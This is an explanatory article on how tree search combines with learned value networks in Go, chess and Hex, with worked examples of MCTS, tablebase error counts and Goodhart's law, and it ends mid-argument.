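# Why search over learned value networks in Go and chess improves play instead of exploiting their errors

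## How game programs combine search with a learned evaluator

Programs that play Go, chess and similar board games choose their moves by combining an evaluator with a search. An evaluator is a function that scores a position without playing the game out from there. The search uses the rules of the game to generate positions that could follow from the current one, applies the evaluator to them, and picks the move that leads to the best scores. In the strongest programs, the evaluator is a neural network, a function with a very large number of weights tuned by training on positions from finished games.

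A value network sometimes scores a lost position as a won one. A search that looks through thousands of positions for high scores ought to find these errors often, because an overrated position can score as high as a good one. A bigger search has more chances of finding one. This concern is an example of Goodhart's law, under which selecting for high values of a measure makes it a worse guide to what it measures.

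More search usually makes these programs stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated the strength of one network from KataGo, a leading Go program. The network played at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, but was much stronger than the best humans with a search of 4,096 positions per move. Its errors were the same in both cases, so the way search uses the network must keep most of them from deciding the move.

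### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. A stone with no neighbours has four liberties in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in the corner. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

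An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. White cannot normally play inside a black group's one-point eye, because the new stone would have no liberties. White can play there if the eye is the group's last liberty, because the stone then captures the group. White can therefore capture a group with a single eye by surrounding it from outside and filling the eye last. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because White would have to fill both at the same time. Go players call a group alive if it can permanently avoid capture and dead if it cannot, even while the dead stones are still on the board. When two neighbouring groups both lack two eyes, the players may enter a capturing race, in which the group that runs out of liberties first comes off the board.

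The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores one for every point they occupy or surround. White also receives compensation for moving second, typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents draws.

Go positions are hard to judge by simple rules because one liberty in a capturing race can decide the fate of forty stones, which usually decides the game. Chess programmers had long written serviceable evaluators by hand, counting material and adding terms for factors such as king safety. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found heuristics that worked for Go, and programs had to learn how to judge positions from game records or from playing themselves.

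### The value network and the policy network

A value network takes a position as input and returns one number, the expected result of the game. Some programs use a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, while others use a probability of winning between 0 and 1. Training compares the network's number with the result of the game the position came from and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference.

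That number is different from the position's true value, which is the result under perfect play by both sides. With a compensation of 7.5 points, the true value of a Go position is either a win or a loss. An output of 0.62 means roughly that the player in question won 62 percent of the training games that reached similar positions. Those games were played by earlier versions of the program, which made mistakes.

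Errors in the value network are unavoidable because its training data cover only a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10^172 possible positions. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reports that KataGo's main training run drew about 241 million samples from 4.2 million games. He also notes that each game gives the value network only one noisy win or loss to learn from.

The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in the same position before any search. These probabilities are called the policy prior. During training, the network learns to imitate the moves that the program's own searches favored. In most programs, the policy and value networks are two outputs of a single network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes this network as (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*), where *s*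 is the position, **p** is the list of move probabilities, and *v* is the value.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the policy as controlling the breadth of the search and the value as controlling its depth. An empty Go board offers 361 points to play on, and the policy's prior concentrates the search on the few worth considering. Wherever the search stops, the value estimate is used instead of playing out the rest of the game.

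### One pass of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, stores the positions it has examined as a tree. The current position is the root, each branch is a move, and the positions at the tips are the leaves. The search makes many passes from the root downwards, and each pass normally adds one position. The number of passes through a position is its visit count, and visits per move are the usual measure of the search budget. (The name recalls older programs, which judged a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game.)

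Suppose Black has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the search has made nine passes so far. Each value is Black's estimated chance of winning, and the priors, visits and values are invented.

| Move | Policy prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.225 | 0.845 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.550 |

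The tenth pass runs as follows.

1. **Select.** The search follows the move with the highest sum of average value and bonus. The rule behind the bonus, PUCT, favours moves with a high prior and few visits; the figures in the table use Wu's version with its constant rounded from 1.1 to 1. Here B comes out on top, although the policy network preferred A. After B it is White's turn, so the search applies the same rule from White's side and follows a reply that looks promising for White. It keeps going until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
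2. **Expand.** The search adds that position to the tree. In this case it is the one after a white reply that no earlier pass had tried.
3. **Evaluate.** The network processes the new position once and returns priors for the moves that follow, together with a value, say 0.30 for Black. If the game had ended at this point, the search would have used the actual result according to the rules instead.
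4. **Back up.** The search carries the 0.30 back along the path and includes it in the average of every move on the way. B's average drops from 0.62 to (3 × 0.62 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.54, and its visit count rises to four.

On the eleventh pass, the sums are about 0.82 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.56 for C, so the search explores A. B looked promising until the search found a strong reply to it. When the search reaches its limit, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

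The 0.30 could itself be the mistake. White's reply may be harmless, in which case the network has underrated Black's position and the search has wrongly lowered its estimate of the best move. A single pass can't distinguish this case from one in which the 0.30 is accurate. But the search can look further along the same line, and each later evaluation there reduces the influence of the first.

Minimax, an older backup rule, gives each position the value of the best move available to the player whose turn it is, assuming that the opponent will also choose the best move. If B's earlier evaluations were all close to 0.62, a minimax search would immediately lower B's value to 0.30, whereas the average has only fallen to 0.54.

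### Four programs, and what each one learns

DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) separately, each time starting from random play against itself. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules, which the search uses to determine what position a move produces, whether the game is over and who has won. The network had to learn which positions and moves are good.

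KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, follows the same plan. It also began from random play, though Wu added some Go-specific inputs by hand. Its networks are public, including those from earlier stages of training, so it is convenient for experiments.

DeepMind's MuZero replaces the game's rules inside the search tree with a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts what follows an action (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). The program receives the list of legal moves only for the position actually on the board.

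Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has the rules of chess built in and uses alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches that cannot change the result. The version that AlphaZero beat in 2017 scored positions with a weighted sum of handcrafted features, but current versions use a small trained network.

### Measuring strength

Ratings for such programs use the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into expected scores. A player with a lead of *d* points should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives about 64 percent, 200 points about 76 percent and 400 points about 91 percent. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and they depend on the pool of opponents. They also do not transfer well between games. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws in high-level chess compress its scale compared with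 Go or shogi.

### Two senses of exploitation

A program exploits its own evaluator when it chooses a move because the evaluator overestimates it. We can test for this by increasing the search budget and checking whether the program's estimate of its chosen move rises while the move's true value falls. In Go, for example, a program might choose a winning move and score it at 0.60 with 100 visits, then switch to a losing move and score it at 0.75 with 10,000 visits. Over many positions, the average estimate would rise with the budget while the share of chosen moves that preserve a win would fall.

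An overestimate alone does not meet this definition. A program might score its chosen moves at 0.75 on average when only 65 percent of them win, and still choose better moves than it did with a smaller search budget. A position that the program misjudges equally at every budget does not meet the definition either, because the extra search neither improves nor worsens the choice.

The test requires true values, which are known for few positions. Exhaustive computation has solved chess endings with up to seven pieces, including kings, and a person can prove who wins in certain Go positions. For other positions, the test has to rely on match results. If a program wins more games when it searches ten times as much, its moves are better on average, at least against opponents of the kind it faced. This is weaker evidence, because more search could still make play worse in some class of positions.

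Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that in two-player games this kind of search converges on the minimax value as the number of visits grows without limit. Given the true rules, an unlimited search would reach the end of every relevant line, where the rules decide the result and the network's errors no longer matter. Search could therefore exploit the evaluator's errors only when its budget is finite.

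An opponent exploiting the program is a different problem from search exploiting the errors of its value network. Game theorists define a player's exploitability as how much more than the game's minimax value the best possible counter-strategy wins against it. Nobody can compute that for Go, but Wang and colleagues obtained a lower bound by training an adversary solely to beat one fixed program. Their adversary lost to human amateurs, yet it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

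The adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo's search limit was raised to 10 million visits, though this sample was smaller, at 50 games. So the adversary was exploiting KataGo at both limits, but KataGo lost less often when it searched more. If KataGo's search had been exploiting errors in its own evaluator in those games, the extra visits should have made its results worse.

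## How much stronger search makes neural game programs

In 2017, DeepMind entered the neural network of AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor of AlphaZero, in a Go tournament both with and without search. Without search, the network played the move that its policy rated most probable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. That is too rare to check by playing the two against each other, so the estimate depends on games with programs rated between them, such as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which beat the European champion in 2015, and AlphaGo Lee (3,739), which beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

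### Strength at different search budgets

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates KataGo's strength at several search budgets, on a scale that rates human professionals. The network alone rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Searching with eight visits per move added about 325 points. With 512 visits, the gain over the network alone was about 1,762 points, which put KataGo at 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. The absolute ratings are uncertain because they depend on a chain of comparisons through other programs. The gain from extra search is more reliable, since networks of very different strengths all gained a similar number of points each time the visits doubled.

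Those gains come from games between KataGo networks. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports matches between AlphaZero and programs of a different design: Stockfish in chess and Elmo, a leading program, in shogi. The opponents always had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, while AlphaZero's time varied. With equal time, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It still won the match with a tenth of Stockfish's time. According to the news report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), Stockfish outscored AlphaZero only once it had 30 times as much time. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2 percent of games with equal time and 46 percent with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

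A more recent chess experiment, in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), varied only the number of search visits per move, keeping the network and opponent fixed. The program scored 32 percent with 200 visits, 54 percent with 400, 66 percent with 1,000 and 75 percent with 1,600. Over the middle and upper part of this range, the fitted trend was a gain of about 81 Elo points per doubling of visits, although the individual steps were noisy.

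How much search improves play also depends on the search rule. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) ran several search rules on the same networks in chess and 9×9 Go, and PUCT was the weakest in almost every comparison. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added a standard tree search to networks trained by a different method, KLENT, which learns values for individual moves instead of whole positions. These networks also played better as the search grew.

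### Trading search for training

Developers can use computing power to train the network for longer or to search more during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-type models of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He then ran some of the 9×9 snapshots with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

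For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. This trade-off held until the search tree was down to a single position, when there was no search left to remove. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than gaining it through training. His explanation for why the two are nearly equal is that search has to improve only the current move, whereas training has to improve the network's output across all the positions that might arise.

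The trade-off implies that a well-trained network can play strongly without any search, and the networks of AlphaGo Zero and KataGo do. Search still added about 2,100 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network and about 1,800 to KataGo's.

Jones could also measure his ratings against perfect play, because a program called MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9. His best models played about as well as MoHex. Most ratings can't be measured against perfect play, and an error that two programs share may never make either lose to the other. KataGo's high rating, for instance, did not show that a weak adversary could beat it. Tests on solved positions can expose such errors.

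### Chess endings with known results

An endgame tablebase lists the result under perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller used tablebases to check the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaZero's method for chess. They covered nine kinds of ending with three or four pieces, counting the kings, and kept every distinct position in which a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that only delayed a win still counted as correct.

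They tested a strong network and a weak one from early in training. Haque (2021), in a thesis of the same title, gives the counts for larger searches as well. Added up over the six four-piece endings, which contain 20.6 million test positions, they are:

| Visits per move | Mistakes, strong network | Mistakes, weak network |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 47,581 (0.23%) | 2,061,880 (10.0%) |
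| 400 | 714 (0.0035%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| 800 | 249 (0.0012%) | 115,659 (0.56%) |
| 1,600 | 89 (0.0004%) | 79,991 (0.39%) |

Search removed a larger share of the strong network's mistakes than of the weak network's. With the strong network, 400 visits removed 98.5 percent of the mistakes, and each further doubling of visits removed almost two thirds of those that remained, compared with about a third for the weak network. Even with 1,600 visits, the weak network made more mistakes than the strong one did without search.

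In every four-piece ending where mistakes remained, each increase in the search budget reduced them. This is direct evidence against the worry that search exploits the evaluator's errors.

The two kinds of player also made mistakes in different kinds of positions. Haque sorted the positions by distance from checkmate. The policy did worst at distances that few positions share, even when mate was close, presumably because its training included few examples. Search corrected most of these errors when mate was near, and its remaining mistakes were mostly in positions far from mate.

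In a few positions, search replaced a correct move with a wrong one. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions where the policy was correct and the search was wrong at all three budgets. Search corrected more than 47,000 mistakes, but these 19 make up over a fifth of the 89 that remained at 1,600 visits.

In one of the 19, each side has a king and a pawn. White wins by pushing the pawn two squares but only draws with a certain king move. The policy gave the push a slightly higher probability than the king move, 0.356 to 0.348. On a scale from −1 to +1, the value network scored the position after the king move slightly higher, at 0.146 against 0.105. The search played the king move at every visit limit up to 1,600.

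In the long winning line, both pawns become queens, and then White wins the black queen with a check along the back rank. The network scored the early positions in this line as close to a draw and gave values above 0.99 only near the end. The search began to reach those late positions at about 2,200 visits and played the push from 2,700 visits onward.

The search had been wrong because it stopped too early, and searching longer solved the problem, but the amount of extra search needed can be very large. Haque also sampled 830,716 positions from a harder ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen, where a win can take up to 131 single moves. In one of these positions, the search chose a winning rook move for its first 36 visits. It then switched to king moves that only draw and did not settle on a winning move again until after 80,000 visits, so stopping at 30 visits would have given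 a better move than stopping at 50,000.

In 27 positions in the sample, the policy was right and all three searches were wrong. Haque attributes such cases to value errors that persist through the positions that follow a move. As visits accumulate, the average value comes to outweigh the policy prior, so a correct prior no longer keeps the search on the right move.

Search still helped overall in this ending, cutting the error rate from 1.86 percent to 0.086 percent at 400 visits and 0.028 percent at 1,600. The reduction at 1,600 visits was 67-fold, compared with more than 500-fold in the four-piece endings. One five-piece ending, picked for its difficulty, can't establish a trend, but it is a reason for caution about how much search helps in positions with 20 or 30 pieces. Search should work best in tablebase endings because they are closest to the end of the game.

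### Go endgames with known results

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, made the same kind of comparison in Go. They used endgame puzzles in which the board splits into separate small areas, because an exact solver can work out their results. The hardest set consists of 22 problems from a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe. In these, White plays first and can win by half a point, but usually only one or two moves win. They also tested altered versions with the same local values and clearer borders between the areas, and 126 easier positions from games that the solver played perfectly.

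With KataGo's strong network, a small search of 100 visits also raised the share of correct moves, from 58 to 74 percent on the original problems, from 62 to 77 percent on the altered ones, and from 94 to 98 percent on the easier positions.

The researchers then doubled the search budget ten times, to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily and reached about 60 percent on the hard problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse, which surprised the researchers.

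In one altered problem, KataGo began to choose a winning move after 1,600 visits, but with a longer search its estimate of that move fell again and it switched to a losing move. In another problem, only one move wins, and KataGo never settled on it, even with more than 200,000 visits. It gave every move a winning chance below 40 percent, although White was winning, and after 25,600 visits it spent almost all of its search on a losing move that the policy had rated low.

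Of these measurements, this one comes closest to showing a search exploiting its own evaluator, but it doesn't establish that. The two hard sets have 22 problems each, so a single problem changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points. Husna and Müller also note that KataGo gave similar values to winning and losing moves, and they suspect that its choice between them was partly chance. If so, the success rate would go up and down as the budget changed, even if extra search did no systematic harm. The results do show that extra search stops being reliably useful when the network doesn't distinguish between the candidate moves.

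These puzzles also leave unusually little room for error, because when perfect play wins by half a point, giving up a single point anywhere on the board loses the game. KataGo did better on the easier positions. Using 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8 percent of full games played from them against the solver.

### Why the gains shrink

Even a constant Elo gain per doubling means diminishing returns, because each doubling adds as much search as was already being done. The gain per doubling also tends to fall. In the 2026 chess experiment, going from 200 to 400 visits added about 158 Elo points, while the next two doublings added an average of about 82 each. The following figures are converted from the results above. They come from different games and opponents, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

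| Program and game | Range of search | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, Go | 8 to 512 visits | about 240 |
| Hex models, 9×9 | steep part of the curve | about 130 |
| 2026 chess network | 400 to 1,600 visits | about 80 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 1/100 of the time to full time | about 65 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1/10 of the time to full time | under 16 |

One cause is the way the search tree branches. If three moves are worth considering in each position, looking one move further ahead requires searching about three times as many positions. Doubling the number of positions therefore adds less than one move of depth, however large the search already is.

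Most move choices are also settled early in the search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the program chose the same move with 600 visits as with 10,000 in 72.4 percent of positions. The extra search changed the move in the other 27.6 percent, and not all of those changes would affect the result.

Perfect play also limits how much search can help, and Jones's curves flatten as they approach it. In chess, draws also shrink the measured differences in strength. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 84 percent of their games at equal time, so the very low figure for chess in the table is a poor measure of how much the moves themselves improved.

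Finally, even a large search leaves some errors unfixed. In the tablebase results, the errors that remained at 1,600 visits were mostly in positions far from the end of the game, including some where the network misjudged a whole line of play.

Jones offers a toy model without these complications in which returns still diminish. Two players each draw as many random numbers as their computing power allows, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the other wins two thirds of the time, about as often as a Hex model beat an opponent with half its compute. Each new draw helps only if it beats all the earlier ones, which becomes less likely as the number of draws grows. But the players in this model can see which of their numbers is highest, while a search has to choose by the network's estimates, and the move with the highest estimate may not be the best one.

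## When picking the highest estimate helps and when it hurts

A small change to Jones's toy model brings it closer to a game program. Each option has a true value, the program sees only an estimate, and

estimate = true value + error.

The program takes the option with the highest estimate. This case has no tree or opponent, so we can work out with simple arithmetic when more options lead to a better choice.

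Whether picking the highest estimate helps depends on the average true value of the options that receive each estimate. If this average keeps rising with the estimate, choosing from a larger set gives a better option on average. If it falls at very high estimates, the highest estimate in a large enough set will be in the range where higher estimates mean worse options on average.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names both cases. In regressional Goodhart, an option with a very high estimate probably has both a high true value and a large positive error. Its true value therefore falls short of the estimate, but stricter selection still finds better options. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this shortfall unavoidable with any inexact measure.

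In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the estimate no longer tracks the true value as it did before, and selecting further can make the result worse. The estimator may have learned a simplified relationship from a limited range of cases, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. The relationship itself may also change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

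The other two categories of Goodhart's law involve more than selection. In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the measure, as the opponents trained to beat KataGo do.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the regressional effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (its errors average zero). Suppose three options all have a true value of 0 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, although the true values are still 0.

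Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Compare the chosen option with the one that is truly best:

1. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as its estimate minus the best option's true value.
2. The chosen option's estimate is no lower than the best option's. The difference in step 1 is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate.
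3. That error averages zero, because the best option is the same whatever the estimates turn out to be. The chosen option's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

The curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options spaced evenly apart, again with errors of standard deviation 1. With a spacing of 1, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the best option wins 73 percent of the time. With a spacing of 2, the overestimate is 0.21 and the best option wins 92 percent of the time. (The original paper had put the overestimates much lower, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

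Errors that the options share do less harm. If a Go network wrongly evaluates a group in the corner as alive, it will probably do so after almost any move elsewhere on the board. The program then overestimates all those moves by the same amount, so its choice among them stays the same.

The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and to shrink noisier estimates more. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the program still picks the same option, but if some are noisier than others, its choice can change. Suppose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 2.0 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6, while an estimate of 2.5 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.5. A program that compares the raw estimates picks the second option, which is worse on average.

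A value network that returns a single number doesn't indicate how far to shrink that estimate. The correction also depends on assumptions about the true values. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which studies the same bias in experiments, warns that shrinkage methods can be especially sensitive to these assumptions after selection. It proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

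*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to overcome, because this sort of correction deals with it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, since the estimates may work well until selection picks options outside the familiar range.

### A worked example

Suppose the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with mean 0, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5 respectively. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118. The largest of 10, 100 or 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, 2.51 or 3.24 respectively, and the highest estimate averages 1.118 times as much. On average, 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80% of the highest estimate is true value and the rest is error.

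| Options | Highest estimate | True value of the choice | Overestimate | True value of the choice, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Without the rare large errors, a larger set increases the overestimate and also gives a better choice.

For the last column, each option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a trap, which has a true value of −1 and an error so large that it always gets the highest estimate. A set of ten contains a trap about 1 percent of the time, a set of 100 about 9.5 percent and a set of 1,000 about 63 percent. The average for 1,000 options is therefore 0.368 × 2.90 − 0.632 × 1, or about 0.43.

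The choice is best with about 100 options. Beyond about 1,400, it is worse than picking an option at random.

Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss these traps. If each trap has an error of +10, the correlation between estimate and true value across all options drops only from 0.89 to 0.86, so the estimators with and without traps would look almost equally good on a random sample. But when the highest estimate is picked from 1,000 options, the average true value of the pick is 2.90 without traps and 0.43 with them.

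The example assumes that the options are independent, that a trap's estimate always beats every ordinary option's, and that all traps are bad. Even if the traps weren't all bad and had an average true value of 0, the choice from 1,000 options would average 1.07, still below the choice from ten.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. Under a normal distribution, an error above four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one above two. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error makes it rarer by the same factor at every size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example of a power law for which this factor is only about 5.7.

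They studied what happens to the true value as selection keeps only a smaller and smaller top fraction of the estimates. For errors that are independent of the true value, they found:

- **Normal true values and normal errors:** the true value keeps rising. Its correlation with the estimate among the selected options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.
- **Bounded true values and exponential errors,** whose tail is heavier than a normal one: the true value rises and then levels off. Further selection is useless but harmless.
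- **Bounded true values and power-law errors:** the true value rises at first, then falls back to the average of an unselected option.
- **Power laws for both:** the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the true values have the heavier tail, the estimate remains an excellent guide under strong selection.

Whether picking the highest estimate helps depends on how very high estimates arise. If errors are normally distributed, a very high estimate most likely comes from a high true value combined with a fairly large error. If errors follow a power law and true values are bounded, it most likely comes from one enormous error. Any option can have such an error, so the estimate is almost useless as a guide to the true value.

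If errors are independent of the options' true values, strong selection can at worst make the choice no better than a random pick. It does worse than random only when the largest errors fall mainly on bad options, as the traps do in the worked example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the chosen option's true value falls without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value.

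Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of true values. They call the effect benign if the true value still reaches its maximum while the correlation fades, weak if it stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. When true values and errors are jointly normal and the true values vary more than the errors, the effect is benign even if the two are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, the paper's formula gives the same factor of 0.8 as the worked example. The effect is strong in a case they construct where the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest errors occur with the lowest true values.

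These results apply to unlimited selection, but a game program's search is finite. In the worked example, choosing from ten options was better than choosing from one, and choosing from 100 was better than choosing from ten, even with the traps, so an experiment limited to those sizes would have shown only improvement.

### Errors in AlphaZero's value network

A value network's errors can't follow a power law, because its output is bounded. On a scale from −1 to +1, no error can exceed 2. But a bounded error can still make the program choose badly. If the network scores a lost position at 0.97 and a won one at 0.90, the program picks the lost one. Whether picking the highest estimate helps or hurts depends mainly on how often the positions with the highest scores are actually lost.

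An error also hurts play only if it affects a choice between moves with different results. If every move loses, overrating one of them doesn't change the result against perfect play.

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues measured these errors in three small games with known results: tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it and Connect Four. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe for 500,000 games with 25 search passes per move, then played it against a perfect opponent and compared its value network's estimates with the true value of every legal position.

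AlphaZero played perfectly, but its value network made many errors, some close to the largest possible. The squared error can reach 4, when the network is certain of a win in a lost position or the reverse. The reported figures imply that about 4 percent of positions had a squared error above 3, which means the network was off by more than 1.7 out of a possible 2.

The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited during training. When the network had to generalize, its average squared error was 1.44, which is worse than predicting a draw for every position, since that would never give a squared error above 1. When training games started from random legal positions instead, so that AlphaZero visited all of them many times, the squared errors above 3 disappeared. This suggests that lack of training data was the main cause, although a network for Go or chess could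 never train on every position.

The larger games have too many positions to check them all, so the researchers deliberately looked for errors. They had AlphaZero play itself for 100,000 games, always choosing the move its search rated lowest, and kept the endgame positions with a squared error above 1. They found 10,241 in the 4×4 game and 52,768 in Connect Four. These counts don't show how common such errors are in normal play, because the method was designed to find them. But three separately trained networks misjudged the positions from the 4×4 game, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

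Grupen and colleagues also found that the policy and value outputs often contradicted each other. In some positions, the policy gave the highest probability to a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training allows this because it scores the two outputs separately and has no term that rewards agreement.

Their measure of this disagreement is less convincing than the individual examples. It converts the values of the positions one move ahead into move probabilities and compares these with the probabilities from AlphaZero's search. The conversion spreads out the probabilities even when the values are perfect. With one winning move and four losing ones, correct values give the winning move a probability of only 65 percent, so a program that always plays it would appear to disagree with a perfect value network. This may partly explain why the network trained from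 random positions scored badly on the measure despite its accurate values.

Grupen and colleagues conclude that search hides the network's faults. This is easy in tic-tac-toe because a game lasts at most nine moves, so even a small search often reaches the end, where the rules determine the result. In Go, most searches stop long before the game ends.

Value networks make both small errors that are unrelated to a position's true value and large errors in unfamiliar positions. When a program picks the move with the highest estimate, the small errors make it too optimistic, but it still benefits from having more moves to choose from. The large errors can make having more moves harmful if the search reaches those positions and the errors determine which move the program picks.

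Suppose KataGo's network badly overrated one in 1,000 of the positions its search examines. A search of 4,096 positions would include about four of them, and a program that simply took the highest estimate would base about 98 percent of its moves on an overrated position. KataGo is superhuman with a search of that size, so either its search reaches such positions much less often, or a single overrated position is not enough to decide the move.

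## What a search tree does to evaluation errors

Tree search combines its 4,096 evaluations through a backup rule, either averaging or minimax, rather than simply taking the highest one. A position six moves deep affects the choice at the root only through the moves that lead to it, and the opponent makes three of those six moves. The backup rule can therefore remove many errors before they reach the root, but it can also add new ones.

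### Finished games and easier positions

When the tree reaches a finished game, the search scores it by the rules, without error. In chess, checkmate can be a few moves away even in the middle of the game. If White can force it, minimax carries the win to the root, whatever values the network gives to the positions in between. If the search averages evaluations instead, the first visit to a finished game adds only one value among many, but each later visit adds the same error-free result.

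Go offers less of this help, because a search from the middle of the game rarely reaches the end. But the moves in the tree can still determine outcomes that the network would otherwise have to predict. For example, to evaluate a capturing race directly, the network has to predict which group will lose. Twelve moves deeper in the tree, the losing group is off the board, and the network only has to evaluate what remains. Chess programs get a similar benefit from quiescence search, which plays out captures before evaluating a position.

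Later positions aren't always easier to judge. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, remarked that the chess evaluators of his time were notoriously inaccurate in the endgame, so a search that traded off the pieces could replace a good estimate with a bad one. In some positions, a network's evaluation is also just as wrong twenty moves later.

### The opponent's replies

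Suppose Black has ten legal moves and all of them lose. The evaluator labels each position as won or lost for Black, and it is wrong 5 percent of the time, independently for each position. If Black evaluates the ten resulting positions directly, the chance that at least one is labeled as won is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

If the search also considers White's ten replies to each move and backs up the results by minimax, a black move looks winning only if Black seems to be winning after every reply. Since the move really loses, at least one reply refutes it by leaving White with a won position. If only one does, the move looks winning only when the evaluator misjudges that reply and gets the other nine right. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.95^9, or 3.2 percent per move. Over ten moves, the chance of at least one false win is about 27 percent.

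With three refutations per move, the evaluator has to misjudge all three to produce a false win. The chance of a false win drops to 0.05^3 × 0.95^7 per move, and the chance of at least one among the ten moves is about 0.09 percent.

This protection depends on the errors being independent. The three refutations may all work for the same reason, such as killing the same black group. If the evaluator always gets all three right or all three wrong, the chance of a false win returns to about 30 percent, the same as with a single refutation.

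The replies also make it harder to recognise a good move. If a black move wins, Black is winning after all ten replies, and the evaluator has to judge all ten positions correctly. This happens about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10), whereas direct evaluation would recognise the winning move 95 percent of the time.

To compare the benefit with the harm, suppose one of Black's ten moves wins and the other nine lose. The program picks at random among the moves that look winning, or among all ten if none does.

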